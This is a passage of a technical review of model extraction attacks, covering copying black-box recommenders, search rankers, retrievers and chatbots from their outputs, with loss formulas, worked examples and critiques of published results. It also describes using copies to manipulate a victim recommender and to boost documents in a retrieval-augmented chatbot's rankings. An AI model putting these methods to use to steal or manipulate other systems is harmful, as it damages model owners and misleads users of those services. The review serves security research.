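| Steam | BERT4Rec | – | – | – | 0.490 | 0.667 |
| Amazon Beauty | NARM | 0.326 | 0.364 | 0.398 | 0.511 | 0.425 |
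| Amazon Beauty | SASRec | 0.036 | 0.125 | 0.242 | 0.213 | 0.357 |
| Amazon Beauty | BERT4Rec | – | – | – | 0.043 | 0.291 |

Beauty is the hardest dataset to copy, with 54,542 products and only about nine purchases per customer. When Yue and colleagues removed rare customers and products until each had at least eight interactions instead of five, the copy's agreement with a SASRec victim rose from 0.651 to 0.791. Denser data may not explain the whole rise, because removing products also shortens the catalogue, which makes overlap more likely.

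The studies disagree about which student architecture works best. Yue and colleagues' NARM students averaged 0.597 across all victims and datasets, ahead of SASRec (0.548) and BERT4Rec (0.471). Wang, Su and colleagues found that students usually did better when their architecture matched the victim's. With 1,000 autoregressive film sequences, a NARM student agreed with a SASRec victim on 0.354 of items, compared with 0.502 for a SASRec student. *Data-Free Model Extraction for Black-box Recommender Systems via Graph Convolutions* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) argues that students overfit to artificial data because their architecture is restricted.

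Yue and colleagues also tested whether a student agrees with its victim closely enough to help manipulate it. They used NARM students to choose items to add to a customer's history so that the victim would promote a chosen product. On films, this worked 94.8% as well as choosing the items with the victim's own weights, compared with 66.2% on Steam and 55.6% on Beauty.

### Popular items crowd out the rest

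On Beauty with 5,000 sequences, random sequences gave a better NARM student than autoregressive ones. In *LLM4MEA*, Zhao, Jing and colleagues (2025) found a much larger gap in the same setting, 0.626 against 0.321. They attribute it to exposure bias. The copier can add only items that the victim recommends, and the victim keeps recommending the same ones. After about 50 rounds, its lists contained almost nothing new, so the student learned little about most of the catalogue.

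In their remedy, a language model simulates a customer by choosing items from each list to suit a consistent set of tastes, and the copier adds enough random sequences to cover about 90% of the catalogue. The language model tends to pick items near the top, so the copier shuffles each list before showing it. The loss is the same one Yue and colleagues used. Across three datasets and three architectures, the average relative gain in top-10 agreement was 38% over autoregressive sequences and 11% over random ones.

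The random sequences seem to account for much of this. On Beauty with NARM, the language model alone reached 0.400, and adding random sequences raised this to 0.639, barely above the 0.626 from random sequences alone. On a dataset of video games, the combination clearly led, scoring 0.673 against 0.607 for autoregressive sequences and 0.576 for random ones. Zhao and colleagues did not test plain autoregressive sequences mixed with random ones, which would avoid the cost of the language model, though that cost is small, at $7.69 for one attack if the model picks five items per list.

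Results for the same method vary widely between studies. For a BERT4Rec victim on Beauty and 5,000 random sequences, Yue and colleagues report an agreement of 0.043, while Zhao and colleagues report 0.701. Implementation differences evidently matter as much as the choice of sequences, so a small improvement over a baseline from another paper is weak evidence that a method is better. A copier with some real customer histories can rely less on artificial ones, as in the few-shot framework in the next section.

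### Imitating a search engine

A search engine's ranker scores passages of text against a query and returns them in order. In *Order-Disorder*, Liu, Kang and colleagues (2022) copied two such rankers, built on the language models MiniLM and BERT-Large. They took 6,980 real Bing queries and, for each, sampled about 400 pairs of passages from the ranker's list. In most pairs, both passages came from the top 25, where the differences are subtle. The other pairs combined a top-25 passage with one ranked lower. The student, a smaller BERT model, learned to score the higher-ranked passage of each pair above the other, without human judgements of relevance.

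On 43 test queries, the student shared 77.0% of its top ten passages with MiniLM and 71.3% with BERT-Large. It had first trained on Google search questions with Wikipedia passages. Without this step, its overlap with MiniLM was 70.9%. For comparison, two rankers that Liu, Kang and colleagues trained identically except for the random seed shared 75.3%.

Good rankers resemble one another anyway, so copying explains only part of these overlaps. Liu, Kang and colleagues also compared each student with the victim it had not copied, a control much like the one Stanton and colleagues proposed for distillation. MiniLM shared 77.0% of its top ten with its own student and 68.4% with BERT-Large's student. BERT-Large shared 71.3% with its own student and 68.6% with MiniLM's. Copying therefore added about 9 points for MiniLM and 3 for BERT-Large. The smaller gain amounts to about 12 of the 430 passages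 in the top tens for 43 queries.

Newer attacks target retrievers, which search a whole collection instead of reordering a short list. Chatbots that look up documents before answering depend on retrievers. *SentAttack* (2026) sends every returned document back as a new query, much as Yue and colleagues feed recommendations back. If the first query returns K documents, the copier sends K more queries, which return up to K² documents. The student learns to rank the original K documents above both the documents from the extra searches, which are related but less relevant, and the results for unrelated queries.

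*The Silent Saboteur* (2025) trains its student in two stages, a coarse one on 6,837 queries and a fine one on differences within the top results. Twenty examples were enough for the fine stage, but only because the student was already a competent retriever. *FlippedRAG* (2025) reports that students can closely imitate even a state-of-the-art retriever. Its most useful evidence is that text designed to raise a document in the student's ranking raised it more in the victim's ranking when the student had trained on the victim's lists than when it had not.

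### Permutation distillation

A chatbot can also rank a set of passages by their relevance to a query. *Is ChatGPT Good at Search?* (Sun and colleagues, 2023) trains a small model on such rankings, a technique the paper calls permutation distillation. Sun and colleagues took 10,000 search queries, found 20 candidate passages for each with BM25, a standard word-matching method, and had ChatGPT rank them, which cost about $40.

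The student scores each passage separately and trains with the RankNet loss. If rᵢ is the victim's rank for passage i, with 1 the best, the loss is

L = Σ over pairs with rᵢ < rⱼ of ln(1 + e^(sⱼ − sᵢ)).

RankNet uses the student's scores, sᵢ and sⱼ, to calculate the probability that passage i belongs above passage j as 1/(1 + e^(sⱼ − sᵢ)). The loss is the cross-entropy between this probability and the correct yes-or-no answer. Sun and colleagues print the difference as sᵢ − sⱼ, which would reward the wrong order and is presumably a misprint. If three passages, listed in their target order, score 2.0, 2.3 and 1.0, the three pairs contribute 0.854, 0.313 and 0.241, for a total of 1.409. Twenty passages make 190 pairs. People who copy chatbots use similar comparisons between whole replies.

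The student, with 435 million weights, averaged 53.03 on eight search tasks from the BEIR benchmark, while its teacher, ChatGPT, averaged 49.37. The scores are nDCG@10, a measure out of 100 that rewards putting relevant passages near the top. The student reached 48.31 with only 500 queries, 51.26 with 1,000 and 53.07 with 3,000, and more queries brought no further gain. The same model trained on human relevance labels never passed 43. The result shows that ChatGPT's rankings make good training data, but Sun and colleagues did not measure how closely the student's rankings agreed with ChatGPT's, so it is unclear how faithful the copy is.

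A likely reason for the student's lead is that ChatGPT ranked passages erratically. Across 97 queries, it left out 153 passages, repeated 14 and refused to rank 7 times. Its rankings also depended heavily on the order of the input passages. On one test set, it scored 65.80 with the passages in BM25's order and 25.17 with them in random order. A student that scores passages one at a time can't make these mistakes, and training on thousands of lists averages out many of the teacher's errors.

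### Pairwise and listwise losses

A listwise loss treats the whole order as one event. The version in Sim4Rec imagines picking items one at a time, each with a probability that depends on its score compared with everything not yet picked:

L = −Σ over listed items k of ln[ e^(s_k) / (Σ over listed items i ≥ k of e^(sᵢ) + Σ over drawn items j of e^(nⱼ)) ].

For the scores in the earlier example, the student picks the victim's top item first with probability 0.255, its second item next with probability 0.462 and its third with probability 0.234. The loss is the sum of their negative logarithms, 1.367 + 0.773 + 1.454 = 3.595. The third item contributes the most because every drawn item counts against it, including the one scored 1.8 that the hinge loss missed. A pairwise loss could have the same advantage if it compared each listed item with every drawn one, since the advantage comes from using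 all the drawn items.

Both kinds of loss handle a truncated list by pushing listed items above unlisted ones, without constraining the order among the unlisted items. Permutation distillation avoids the problem because the language model orders every passage it receives.

Ties are harder, because a list still has to put tied items in some order. If the victim always breaks a tie the same way, every loss here trains the student to score one item above the other, even though the victim scores them equally. The hinge loss stops widening the gap between the two scores once it reaches the margin, while RankNet and the listwise loss keep widening it, though more and more weakly.

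If the victim's order varies from one answer to the next, as a chatbot's can, RankNet recovers some of the missing information about scores. If the victim ranks A above B in 70% of its answers, the average RankNet loss is lowest when A's score is higher than B's by ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. For an even split, it is lowest when the scores are equal. With only two items, the listwise loss is identical to RankNet's. The average hinge loss with a margin of 0.5 is lowest at a gap of 0.5 whether the victim ranks A first 51% or 99% of the time, so the gap shows which item usually ranks higher but not how often.

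Averaging removes errors less easily when the wrong items are unrelated to the query. Zhao and colleagues replaced 10% of each recommendation list with random items, and their student's agreement with a NARM victim on Beauty fell from 0.639 to 0.448. The hinge loss trains the student to rank each random item above the real one below it. A listwise loss would also treat the random item as the right choice at its position, so it has no obvious protection against these errors.

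Direct comparisons don't settle whether pairwise or listwise losses are better. Using the same ChatGPT rankings, Sun and colleagues got an average of 50.53 on BEIR with RankNet, which is pairwise, and 47.74 with a listwise loss. But that listwise loss uses only the top passage and ignores the other 19 positions, so the comparison mostly shows that the rest of the ranking is useful. LambdaLoss, which gives more weight to pairs whose swap would change nDCG the most, scored 49.77 on BEIR but beat RankNet by more than a point on two other test sets. Sim4Rec outperforms the older pairwise method, but it changes both the loss and the query sequences.

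*A Cognitive Distribution and Behavior-Consistent Framework for Black-Box Attacks on Recommender Systems* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines the two kinds. It keeps the hinge loss of Yue and colleagues and adds a KL divergence between the student's probabilities for the listed items and a target distribution. The item at position j gets a value of αʲ⁻¹, and a softmax (the usual conversion from scores to probabilities) with a temperature of 0.5 turns these values into the target. With the best setting, α = 0.97, the first of 100 items gets a probability of about 3.3% and the last about 0.5%. The target is the same for every list, so it can't recover the real gaps between the victim's scores, but it gives more weight to mistakes near the top.

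Their student had the highest top-10 agreement for all nine combinations of dataset and architecture, but some of the leads are doubtful. For NARM on films, agreement rose from 0.747 to 0.757. The baseline figures for this combination match those of Yue and colleagues to the last digit even though the victim is slightly different, which suggests that Zhang, Li and colleagues copied the numbers without re-running the method. For NARM on Beauty, they report a rise from 0.381 to 0.468, but Yue and colleagues had reached 0.425 with the original loss. Lowering α to 0.7, which makes the target almost flat beyond the first 15 or so items, reduced agreement on films to about 0.69. The lower part of the list therefore seems worth learning from, even when the copier cares only about the top ten.

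## Correcting the student where its ranking differs from the victim's

Most of the randomly drawn items in the pairwise loss teach the student little because it already gives them low scores. A copier can compare the student's ranking with the victim's and train on the items the student has misplaced. This comparison needs no extra queries because it uses answers the copier already has, unlike disagreement between two students, which helps a copier choose queries.

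### Dual Correction

The method began in ordinary distillation, where the same party has both models. *Dual Correction Strategy for Ranking Distillation in Top-N Recommender System* (Lee and Kim, 2021) trained a small recommender to imitate one with ten times as many weights. It started from Relaxed Ranking Distillation (RRD), whose listwise loss was later used in Sim4Rec. RRD keeps training the student on the teacher's top items even after the student has learned their order.

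Lee and Kim call an item underestimated if the student ranks it lower than the teacher does, and overestimated if the student ranks it higher. They pick items to correct at random, favouring large errors. The chance of picking an underestimated item is proportional to

tanh(0.001 × (student's rank − teacher's rank)),

where rank 1 is the best. The tanh function rises steadily at first and then levels off at 1. An item that is 10 places too low gets a value of 0.01, one that is 1,000 places too low gets 0.76, and one that is 5,000 places too low gets almost exactly 1. For overestimated items, the two ranks swap places in the formula.

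Every five passes through the training data, the method draws 40 underestimated and 40 overestimated items for each user. An extra listwise loss trains the student to put the underestimated items in the teacher's order and all the overestimated ones below them. This can reverse the teacher's order for some pairs. Suppose the teacher ranks item P 4,000th and the student ranks it 1,000th, while the teacher ranks item Q 10,000th and the student ranks it 13,000th. P is overestimated and Q is underestimated, so the loss pushes Q above P, although the teacher ranks P higher. Lee and Kim also keep the RRD loss, which protects the order of the top items.

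The correction is "dual" because it also covers the ranking of users for each item. The teacher ranks the users most likely to want the item, and the student corrects its errors against that ranking.

On data from Foursquare, an app for finding places to visit, the teacher put a user's held-out place in its top five 56.2% of the time. The student did so 49.8% of the time when trained without a teacher, 51.3% with RRD and 54.7% with Dual Correction. With both user-side and item-side rankings but no focus on errors, it reached 53.2%. Focusing on errors accounts for about 1.5 of the 3.4 points gained over RRD, and the item-side rankings account for the rest. For the top ten, the focus on errors accounts for about three-quarters of the gain.

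*Rejuvenating Cross-Entropy Loss in Knowledge Distillation for Recommender Systems* (Zhu and Zhang, 2025) compared Dual Correction with RRD in 15 combinations of dataset and models. Dual Correction's recall in the top ten ranged from 1.6% below RRD's to 8.4% above it, and was about 3% higher on average.

The loss should also include the items the student itself ranks highest. If it covers only the teacher's top items, it can be low even when the student ranks a hundred other items above all of them, because the loss ignores those other items. Zhu and Zhang prove that reducing the cross-entropy on a set of items raises a lower bound on ranking quality, provided that the set includes every item the student ranks above any of its members. The teacher's top items seldom meet this condition, since the student often ranks them low, especially early in training. *Confidence Calibration for Recommender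 Systems and Its Applications* (2024), which also samples items by the gap between their teacher and student ranks, reports instead that the student already ranks most of the teacher's top items highly. The amount left to correct probably depends on the models and on how far training has gone.

### The bidirectional repair loss

An outsider can't use Dual Correction as it stands. The victim returns only the items above its cut-off, so the outsider can't tell how far the student has misplaced an item below it. The item-side correction also needs a ranking of users for each item, which a recommendation service doesn't return.

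Zhang and Liu (2024), in *Few-Shot Model Extraction Attacks Against Sequential Recommender Systems*, adapted the idea to a list of the victim's top 100 items. They kept the pairwise loss and added a "bidirectional repair loss", which classifies the listed items as underestimated or overestimated and pairs each with another item, roughly the one it should swap places with.

For an underestimated item, the copier looks for a partner in the student's list, starting at the item's rank in the victim's list and moving down to the first item that the victim's list doesn't contain. If the victim ranks a film 20th and the student ranks it 33rd, the search starts at the student's 20th place. For an overestimated item, the partner is at or above the position where the victim would put the overestimated item. Zhang and Liu don't specify whether this partner has to be on the victim's list. It should be,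 because otherwise the loss would push a listed item below an unlisted one.

Suppose the victim lists five items, A to E, and the student ranks them as follows, with an unlisted item X in third place.

| Position | Victim's list | Student's ranking | Student's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | D | 3.0 |
| 2 | B | B | 2.6 |
| 3 | C | X | 2.2 |
| 4 | D | A | 2.0 |
| 5 | E | E | 1.5 |
| 6 | – | C | 1.0 |

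The student underestimates A, which the victim ranks first. The copier goes down the student's ranking from first place, skips D and B because the victim also lists them, and pairs A with X. The student also underestimates C, which the victim ranks third. The student has X in third place, so the copier pairs C with X too. The student overestimates D, which the victim ranks fourth. The student has A in fourth place, so the copier pairs D with A. B and E are already in the right places.

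The evident aim is to raise A and C above X and lower D below A. With a margin of 0.5, the value Zhang and Liu used, a loss that does this is

L_low = average of max(0, s(partner) − s(underestimated item) + 0.5),

L_high = average of max(0, s(overestimated item) − s(partner) + 0.5),

where s is the student's score. A contributes 2.2 − 2.0 + 0.5 = 0.7 and C contributes 2.2 − 1.0 + 0.5 = 1.7, so L_low is 1.2. D gives an L_high of 3.0 − 2.0 + 0.5 = 1.5.

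The ordinary pairwise loss already handles part of this. It compares A with B and C with D, so it raises A and C and lowers D. But it lowers X only if X is among the randomly drawn items. The repair loss always finds X, and Zhu and Zhang prove that the loss must include items of this kind.

The repair loss is less useful for ordering items that belong on the list. If the student's top 100 contains exactly the victim's 100 items in the wrong order, there are no unlisted items to pair them with, so the half of the loss for underestimated items contributes nothing.

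### Errors in the printed formulas

Zhang and Liu's printed formulas don't do what their text describes. Both halves of the repair loss appear as

−average of max(0, s(misplaced item) − s(partner) + 0.5).

Because of the minus sign, training increases the expression inside the average, which raises the misplaced item and lowers its partner. This is the right direction for underestimated items, but the worst errors get no correction. For A, the expression is 2.0 − 2.2 + 0.5 = 0.3, so training raises A. For C, it is 1.0 − 2.2 + 0.5 = −0.7, which the formula replaces with zero, so C gets no gradient even though it is further out of place than A. D is overestimated, but the printed formula pushes it further up.

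Removing the minus signs would correct the overestimated half but make the other half push underestimated items down. The main pairwise loss, as printed, has the same fault as the underestimated half. It has no effect on badly misordered pairs and pushes correctly ordered ones further apart without limit. The main loss comes from Yue and colleagues, who print it with the correct signs, so the sign errors are probably misprints. If the experiments used the printed formulas, that could partly explain why the repair loss helped so little.

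### A sampler and a switch

The other half of the framework generates queries using some real customer histories, at most 10% of the dataset. Autoregressive sequences contain only items that the victim recommends, while real customers sometimes choose something else. Zhang and Liu train two small components to imitate both kinds of choice.

1. The copier cuts each real history into shorter ones and checks whether the customer's next item is on the victim's list for that shorter history.
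2. If it is, the example trains the sampler, a self-attention network that learns to pick the customer's actual choice from the 100 listed items.
3. All the examples train the switch, which predicts from the history so far whether the next item will come from the list.
4. To build an artificial sequence, the copier consults the switch at each step. The next item then comes either from the victim's list, chosen by the sampler, or from a random draw over the whole catalogue.

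The student never trains on the real histories, which makes the comparison with data-free methods fairer. However, the budget is less strict than it looks, because sorting the histories in the first step requires the victim's list for each one, and Zhang and Liu count only artificial sequences as queries. If 10% means a tenth of the customers, that is about 33,000 histories on Steam, more than six times the budget of 5,000 sequences. That is also a lot of data for an attack described as few-shot, though on MovieLens the same share is only about 600 histories.

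### Results with 5,000 queries

The table shows top-10 agreement when the student and victim share an architecture. The "new queries" come from the sampler and switch, trained on 10% of the real data. The last column gives results for the full framework.

| Dataset | Architecture | Random | Autoregressive | Autoregressive with repair loss | New queries | New queries with repair loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
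| MovieLens-1M | NARM | 0.605 | 0.740 | 0.746 | 0.749 | 0.752 |
| MovieLens-1M | SASRec | 0.512 | 0.664 | 0.665 | 0.729 | 0.733 |
| MovieLens-1M | BERT4Rec | 0.490 | 0.605 | 0.605 | 0.607 | 0.609 |
| Steam | NARM | 0.635 | 0.698 | 0.712 | 0.767 | 0.769 |
| Steam | SASRec | 0.561 | 0.704 | 0.706 | 0.710 | 0.711 |
| Steam | BERT4Rec | 0.482 | 0.664 | 0.664 | 0.664 | 0.669 |
| Amazon Beauty | NARM | 0.501 | 0.410 | 0.426 | 0.648 | 0.651 |
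| Amazon Beauty | SASRec | 0.211 | 0.361 | 0.362 | 0.370 | 0.371 |
| Amazon Beauty | BERT4Rec | 0.051 | 0.285 | 0.341 | 0.520 | 0.520 |

Zhang and Liu don't state that they left the repair loss out of the "new queries" figures, but the 0.749 for NARM on MovieLens matches their separate result with the repair loss turned off.

The full framework has the highest agreement in every row. On average it beats autoregressive sequences by 0.073, and the new queries account for about 97% of that gain. Three-quarters of the improvement from the queries comes from two rows, NARM and BERT4Rec on Beauty. In four of the nine rows, the full framework gains 0.01 or less.

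Zhang and Liu's framework doesn't always beat both baselines on recommendation quality, though they say it beats them throughout. For SASRec on Beauty, the framework's student has an NDCG of 0.252 (on a scale from 0 to 1), compared with 0.304 for the student trained on random sequences and 0.314 for the victim. It scores lower even though it matches the victim's top recommendation 67.6% of the time, up from 34.7% with autoregressive sequences. Students trained on random sequences also rank the real next item in the top ten more often for NARM on Beauty (0.469 against 0.464), SASRec on Beauty (0.421 against 0.420) and BERT4Rec on MovieLens (0.794 against 0.774).

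### The repair loss adds little

The repair loss raised agreement by 0.011 on average with autoregressive sequences, and more than half of that came from BERT4Rec on Beauty. With the new queries, it added 0.002 on average and nothing for BERT4Rec on Beauty.

Even these differences may be noise. Yue and colleagues had already reported 0.747 on MovieLens and 0.425 on Beauty for NARM with autoregressive sequences and no repair loss. Zhang and Liu's own runs of that baseline scored slightly lower, at 0.740 and 0.410, and adding the repair loss raised the scores to 0.746 and 0.426, about the same as Yue and colleagues' results without it.

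The weight on the repair loss is also tiny. Zhang and Liu got their best result with weights of 0.00001 on the underestimated half and 0.000001 on the overestimated half. In the five-item example, the comparisons between neighbouring items give a pairwise loss of 0.9, while the two halves of the repair loss together add about 0.0000135.

Across 25 combinations of weights for NARM on MovieLens, agreement ranged only from 0.7491 to 0.7523. The lowest score came from turning the repair loss off. Turning on just the overestimated half raised the score to 0.7511 with a weight of one hundred-millionth, but only to 0.7499 with a weight a thousand times larger. A real effect would be unlikely to behave this way. None of the weights tested exceeded 0.00001, whereas Lee and Kim's corrections worked best at around 0.001 to 0.01, so a stronger repair loss with the right signs might do better.

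Other changes to the loss seem to have larger effects. Zhang and colleagues added a position-weighted target to the pairwise loss and report 0.724 for SASRec on MovieLens, compared with 0.662 for the pairwise loss alone. An earlier method that mixes two pairwise losses reached 0.711 in the same comparison. These gains may not come entirely from the loss, because Zhang and colleagues' description of sequence generation also allows for different ways of picking the next item.

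### What makes the new queries better

Neither the sampler nor the switch, which are meant to make artificial customers behave like real ones, predicts real behaviour well. On a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect, the sampler scored between 0.53 and 0.67. The switch scored 0.69 to 0.81 on MovieLens and Beauty, but only 0.51 to 0.57 on Steam.

The new queries can help even when the switch is close to guessing. On Steam with 1% of the real data, the switch for NARM scored 0.513, yet agreement rose from 0.698 to 0.762. A switch this poor can still learn how often customers leave the list, but not when. It then inserts random items at a realistic rate, and the gain may come from these items, because they show the student parts of the catalogue that the victim seldom recommends.

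Results from Zhao and colleagues also suggest that, on the Beauty dataset, covering the catalogue matters more than using realistic sequences. When they gave the autoregressive attack some short histories from real customers, NARM's agreement rose from 0.321 to 0.466, still well below the 0.626 reached with random sequences alone. Zhang and Liu didn't try inserting random items at a fixed rate, a test that would show whether the sampler and switch are needed.

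The amount of real data made little difference. Zhang and Liu describe the improvement from using 1% of the data as substantial, but on MovieLens that holds only for SASRec, which rose from 0.664 to 0.719. NARM went from 0.740 to 0.741, and BERT4Rec fell from 0.605 to 0.594. Increasing the data from 1% to 10% raised agreement by 0.01 on average across all nine combinations. The largest increase was for NARM on Beauty, from 0.618 to 0.648.

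Sim4Rec provides separate evidence that the choice of sequences matters. When Wang and colleagues left out the generator's initial training on adjusted autoregressive sequences, top-10 agreement fell by 0.147 on average. Leaving out the later stage, which rewards the generator for finding the student's errors, lowered it by 0.065. A generator trained only to find the student's errors produced sequences unlike those of real customers, so the student used its queries to correct mistakes that matter little in normal use.

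## Copying a language model from its written answers

A classifier picks from a fixed set of classes and a recommender from a fixed catalogue, but a chatbot can return almost any text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^1,500 possible 300-token answers. The victim model assigns a probability to each, but the copier usually sees only one randomly drawn answer to a prompt and can't tell whether its wording was typical or rare.

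A written answer still contains much more information than a class label. The victim chooses each token from its whole vocabulary, so a 300-token answer works like 300 hard labels, each for a slightly longer piece of text. Together they could carry up to about 5,000 bits, but the real figure is far lower because most words are easy to guess from the ones before them.

Some services have returned probabilities for a few candidate tokens at each step. But these are hard to use if the student and victim split text into different tokens, as *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out. Plain text avoids this problem because the student can split it in its own way.

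### Fine-tuning on collected answers

In sequence-level distillation, the copier sends prompts, records the answers and fine-tunes the student on them, which means continuing the training of an existing model. *SODA* (2026) traces the method to a 2016 paper by Yoon Kim and Alexander Rush and describes it as the standard approach when only text is available. For a prompt x and a victim's answer with tokens y₁, …, y_N, the loss is

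L = −Σ ln S(yⱼ | x, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁),

where S is the student's probability for the victim's next token, given the prompt and the victim's earlier tokens. If the student gives the three tokens of a short answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25, the loss is 0.693 + 0.223 + 1.386 ≈ 2.303. The student would have written this exact answer with probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.1, and training raises that probability.

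Averaged over many random answers, this loss is the cross-entropy between the two models' probabilities for whole texts, so it is lowest when those probabilities match. In principle, a student can therefore learn the hidden probabilities from text alone. If the victim starts 70% of its replies to a certain kind of question with "Yes" and 30% with "Certainly", a student trained on a thousand of these replies will learn roughly that split. It can't learn the split from a service that always returns the most likely token.

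Fine-tuning also doesn't teach the student to recover from its own mistakes. During training, the student always predicts the next token after the victim's words, but in use it has to continue from its own words, including mistakes the victim would not have made. The copier can try to get more from a limited number of queries by choosing better prompts or by training the student on text the student has written.

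### Lion

The image attack DFME looks for disagreement between victim and student by making small changes to pixels, but a copier can't do the same with words. *Lion* (Jiang, Chan and colleagues, 2023) instead used the victim, ChatGPT, to search for disagreement. ChatGPT answered the prompts, graded the student's answers and wrote new prompts. The student was LLaMA, an open language model from Meta, in versions with 7 and 13 billion weights. The copier started with 52,000 instructions from Alpaca, an earlier copying project, and repeated three steps.

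1. The copier fine-tunes the student on ChatGPT's answers to the current instructions.
2. The student and ChatGPT both answer every instruction collected so far. ChatGPT scores each pair of answers twice, with the order swapped, because it tends to favour one position. An instruction counts as hard if ChatGPT's average score is at least 1 point above the student's.
3. ChatGPT writes 6,000 new instructions. Half resemble the hard ones, and half come from the same fields as the easy ones but cover less common requests. The copier discards any that overlap too much with existing instructions and trains on the rest in the next round.

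Three rounds produced 70,000 training examples. On AGIEval, a set of questions from standardised exams, the larger student scored 34.2%, compared with 47.2% for ChatGPT and 29.3% for Vicuna, another LLaMA model trained on ChatGPT conversations. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, it scored 36.2%, compared with 48.9% for ChatGPT and 23.3% for Vicuna.

The lead over Vicuna on the second test is partly an artefact of the scoring, which took the first capital letter in a reply as the answer. A reply beginning "The answer is B" would count as T. Vicuna scored 1.2% on a task with seven options, where guessing would give about 14%, so many of its replies must have been in the wrong format.

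Jiang and colleagues' own variations are better evidence that hard instructions help. The smaller student scored 24.3% on BIG-Bench Hard and 22.1% on AGIEval when new instructions were based only on easy ones. It scored 30.8% and 24.3% when they were based only on hard ones, and 32.0% and 26.3% with an equal mix.

The figure of 70,000 examples greatly understates the number of queries. Jiang and colleagues report about 450,000 calls to ChatGPT for one student, which cost nearly $900. Grading 52,000, then 58,000, then 64,000 instructions twice each would take 348,000 calls. Finding the student's weaknesses therefore probably used about three-quarters of the calls, compared with 29% for DFME.

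### LoRD

Companies usually finish training a chatbot by having people compare pairs of answers, then making the preferred kind more likely. Liang, Ye and colleagues (2024) argue in *"Yes, My LoRD." Guiding Language Model Extraction with Locality Reinforced Distillation* that a copy should learn in a similar way. Their method, LoRD, uses the victim's answer to decide which of the student's two drafts is better.

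1. The student writes two drafts in reply to a prompt.
2. As training moves the student towards the victim's answer, the copier checks how much the probability of each draft has changed.
3. The draft that gained more becomes the preferred one, y⁺, and the other becomes the rejected one, y⁻. If the preferred draft falls short of set thresholds for its probability and its gain, the victim's answer replaces it.

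The idea behind the second step is that a change making the victim's answer more likely should also make similar answers more likely. The loss for one prompt is

L = σ( ln[S(y⁻)/S(y⁺)] + clip(ln[S(y⁻)/S(y_V)]) ),

where y_V is the victim's answer and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The first term trains the student to prefer y⁺ to y⁻. The second trains it to prefer the victim's answer to y⁻, and the clip function limits how much this term can contribute. Without the second term, the student would mostly be rewarding itself. If y⁺ is four times as likely as y⁻, and y_V is exactly as likely as y⁻, the loss is σ(−ln 4) = 0.2.

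The table shows results for an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 student copying GPT-3.5-turbo. The translation scores are BLEU-4, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 1. The PIQA and TruthfulQA scores are accuracies. PIQA tests everyday physical reasoning, and TruthfulQA covers questions people often answer wrongly.

| Task | Queries | Student before | Fine-tuning | LoRD | Victim |
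|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech to English | 16 | 0.105 | 0.245 | 0.249 | 0.313 |
| German to English | 16 | 0.130 | 0.302 | 0.308 | 0.377 |
| Finnish to English | 16 | 0.085 | 0.173 | 0.196 | 0.252 |
| PIQA | 64 | 0.622 | 0.760 | 0.785 | 0.828 |
| TruthfulQA | 64 | 0.391 | 0.381 | 0.408 | 0.414 |

Most of the improvement in translation comes from plain fine-tuning. Sixteen examples can't teach a model Czech, so the student probably already knew some Czech and just learned what kind of output to give. LoRD's further gains are small for Czech and German and larger for Finnish and PIQA. The TruthfulQA result is too noisy to interpret, since the fine-tuned student's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.17 over five runs. On summarisation, Liang and colleagues found no statistical difference between the two methods.

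A student trained on the victim's probabilities for candidate words reached 0.759 on PIQA, no better than fine-tuning on text alone. With this few examples, the main obstacle to copying doesn't seem to be that the victim hides its probabilities.

Liang and colleagues also argue that LoRD needs far fewer queries than fine-tuning in theory. The number of queries needed to cover every possible question and answer grows exponentially with the length of both for fine-tuning, but only with the length of the question for LoRD, because the student explores possible answers itself. Both numbers are impossibly large for any real attack, so the argument is little help in predicting what happens with 16 or 64 queries. They also show that, with enough samples, all the methods they compare would ideally reach the same result.

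### Black-box on-policy distillation

In "on-policy" training, the student learns from text it has written itself. When the copier owns both models, the teacher can supply probabilities for each token the student writes. An outsider has no such feedback, so Chi and colleagues train a second network to provide it. Their method, Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD), works like a GAN: the student is the generator, and the second network judges its writing.

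The judge J starts as a copy of the student with an added output that gives a single score to a prompt and its answer. For each prompt x, the copier has one recorded answer from the victim, y_V, and a new answer from the student, y_S. The judge trains to lower

L = −ln σ( J(x, y_V) − J(x, y_S) ),

while the student trains to raise J(x, y_S). The judge's loss has the same form as RankNet's pairwise loss, applied to two whole replies. If the judge gives the victim's answer 2.0 and the student's 0.5, the loss is about 0.20. If the student improves until its answer scores 1.8, the loss rises to about 0.60, and the judge has to find subtler differences.

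The copier can't calculate how the score changes with the student's weights, because the student's answers are made of discrete tokens, which don't change smoothly as the weights change. The copier therefore trains the student with reinforcement learning. The student writes several answers to each prompt, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. This needs no new queries, because the judge reuses the recorded answers.

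Chi and colleagues collected 200,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat and trained a student on them in three passes. The first pass fine-tuned the student in the ordinary way and gave the judge its initial training. The next two used GAD. A 7-billion-weight student trained this way scored 50.8 on their main test, compared with 49.2 from fine-tuning alone and 49.0 when the judge had no initial training.

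In that test, GPT-4o wrote a reference answer to each prompt and scored the model's answer against it. The table shows scores on held-out prompts from the same chat collection and averages over three other prompt sets. GPT-5-Chat itself scored 51.7 on the chat prompts and averaged 49.8 on the others.

| Student | Chat, before | Chat, fine-tuning | Chat, GAD | Others, before | Others, fine-tuning | Others, GAD |
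|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion weights | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 46.0 | 46.2 | 47.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 48.3 | 48.3 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 49.5 | 49.1 | 51.0 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 46.6 | 47.4 | 48.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 47.6 | 48.4 | 49.5 |

GAD beat fine-tuning in every case, and in almost all comparisons human raters also preferred its answers more than half the time. GAD's gains on the other prompts are more notable because fine-tuning gave the Qwen students little or no improvement there.

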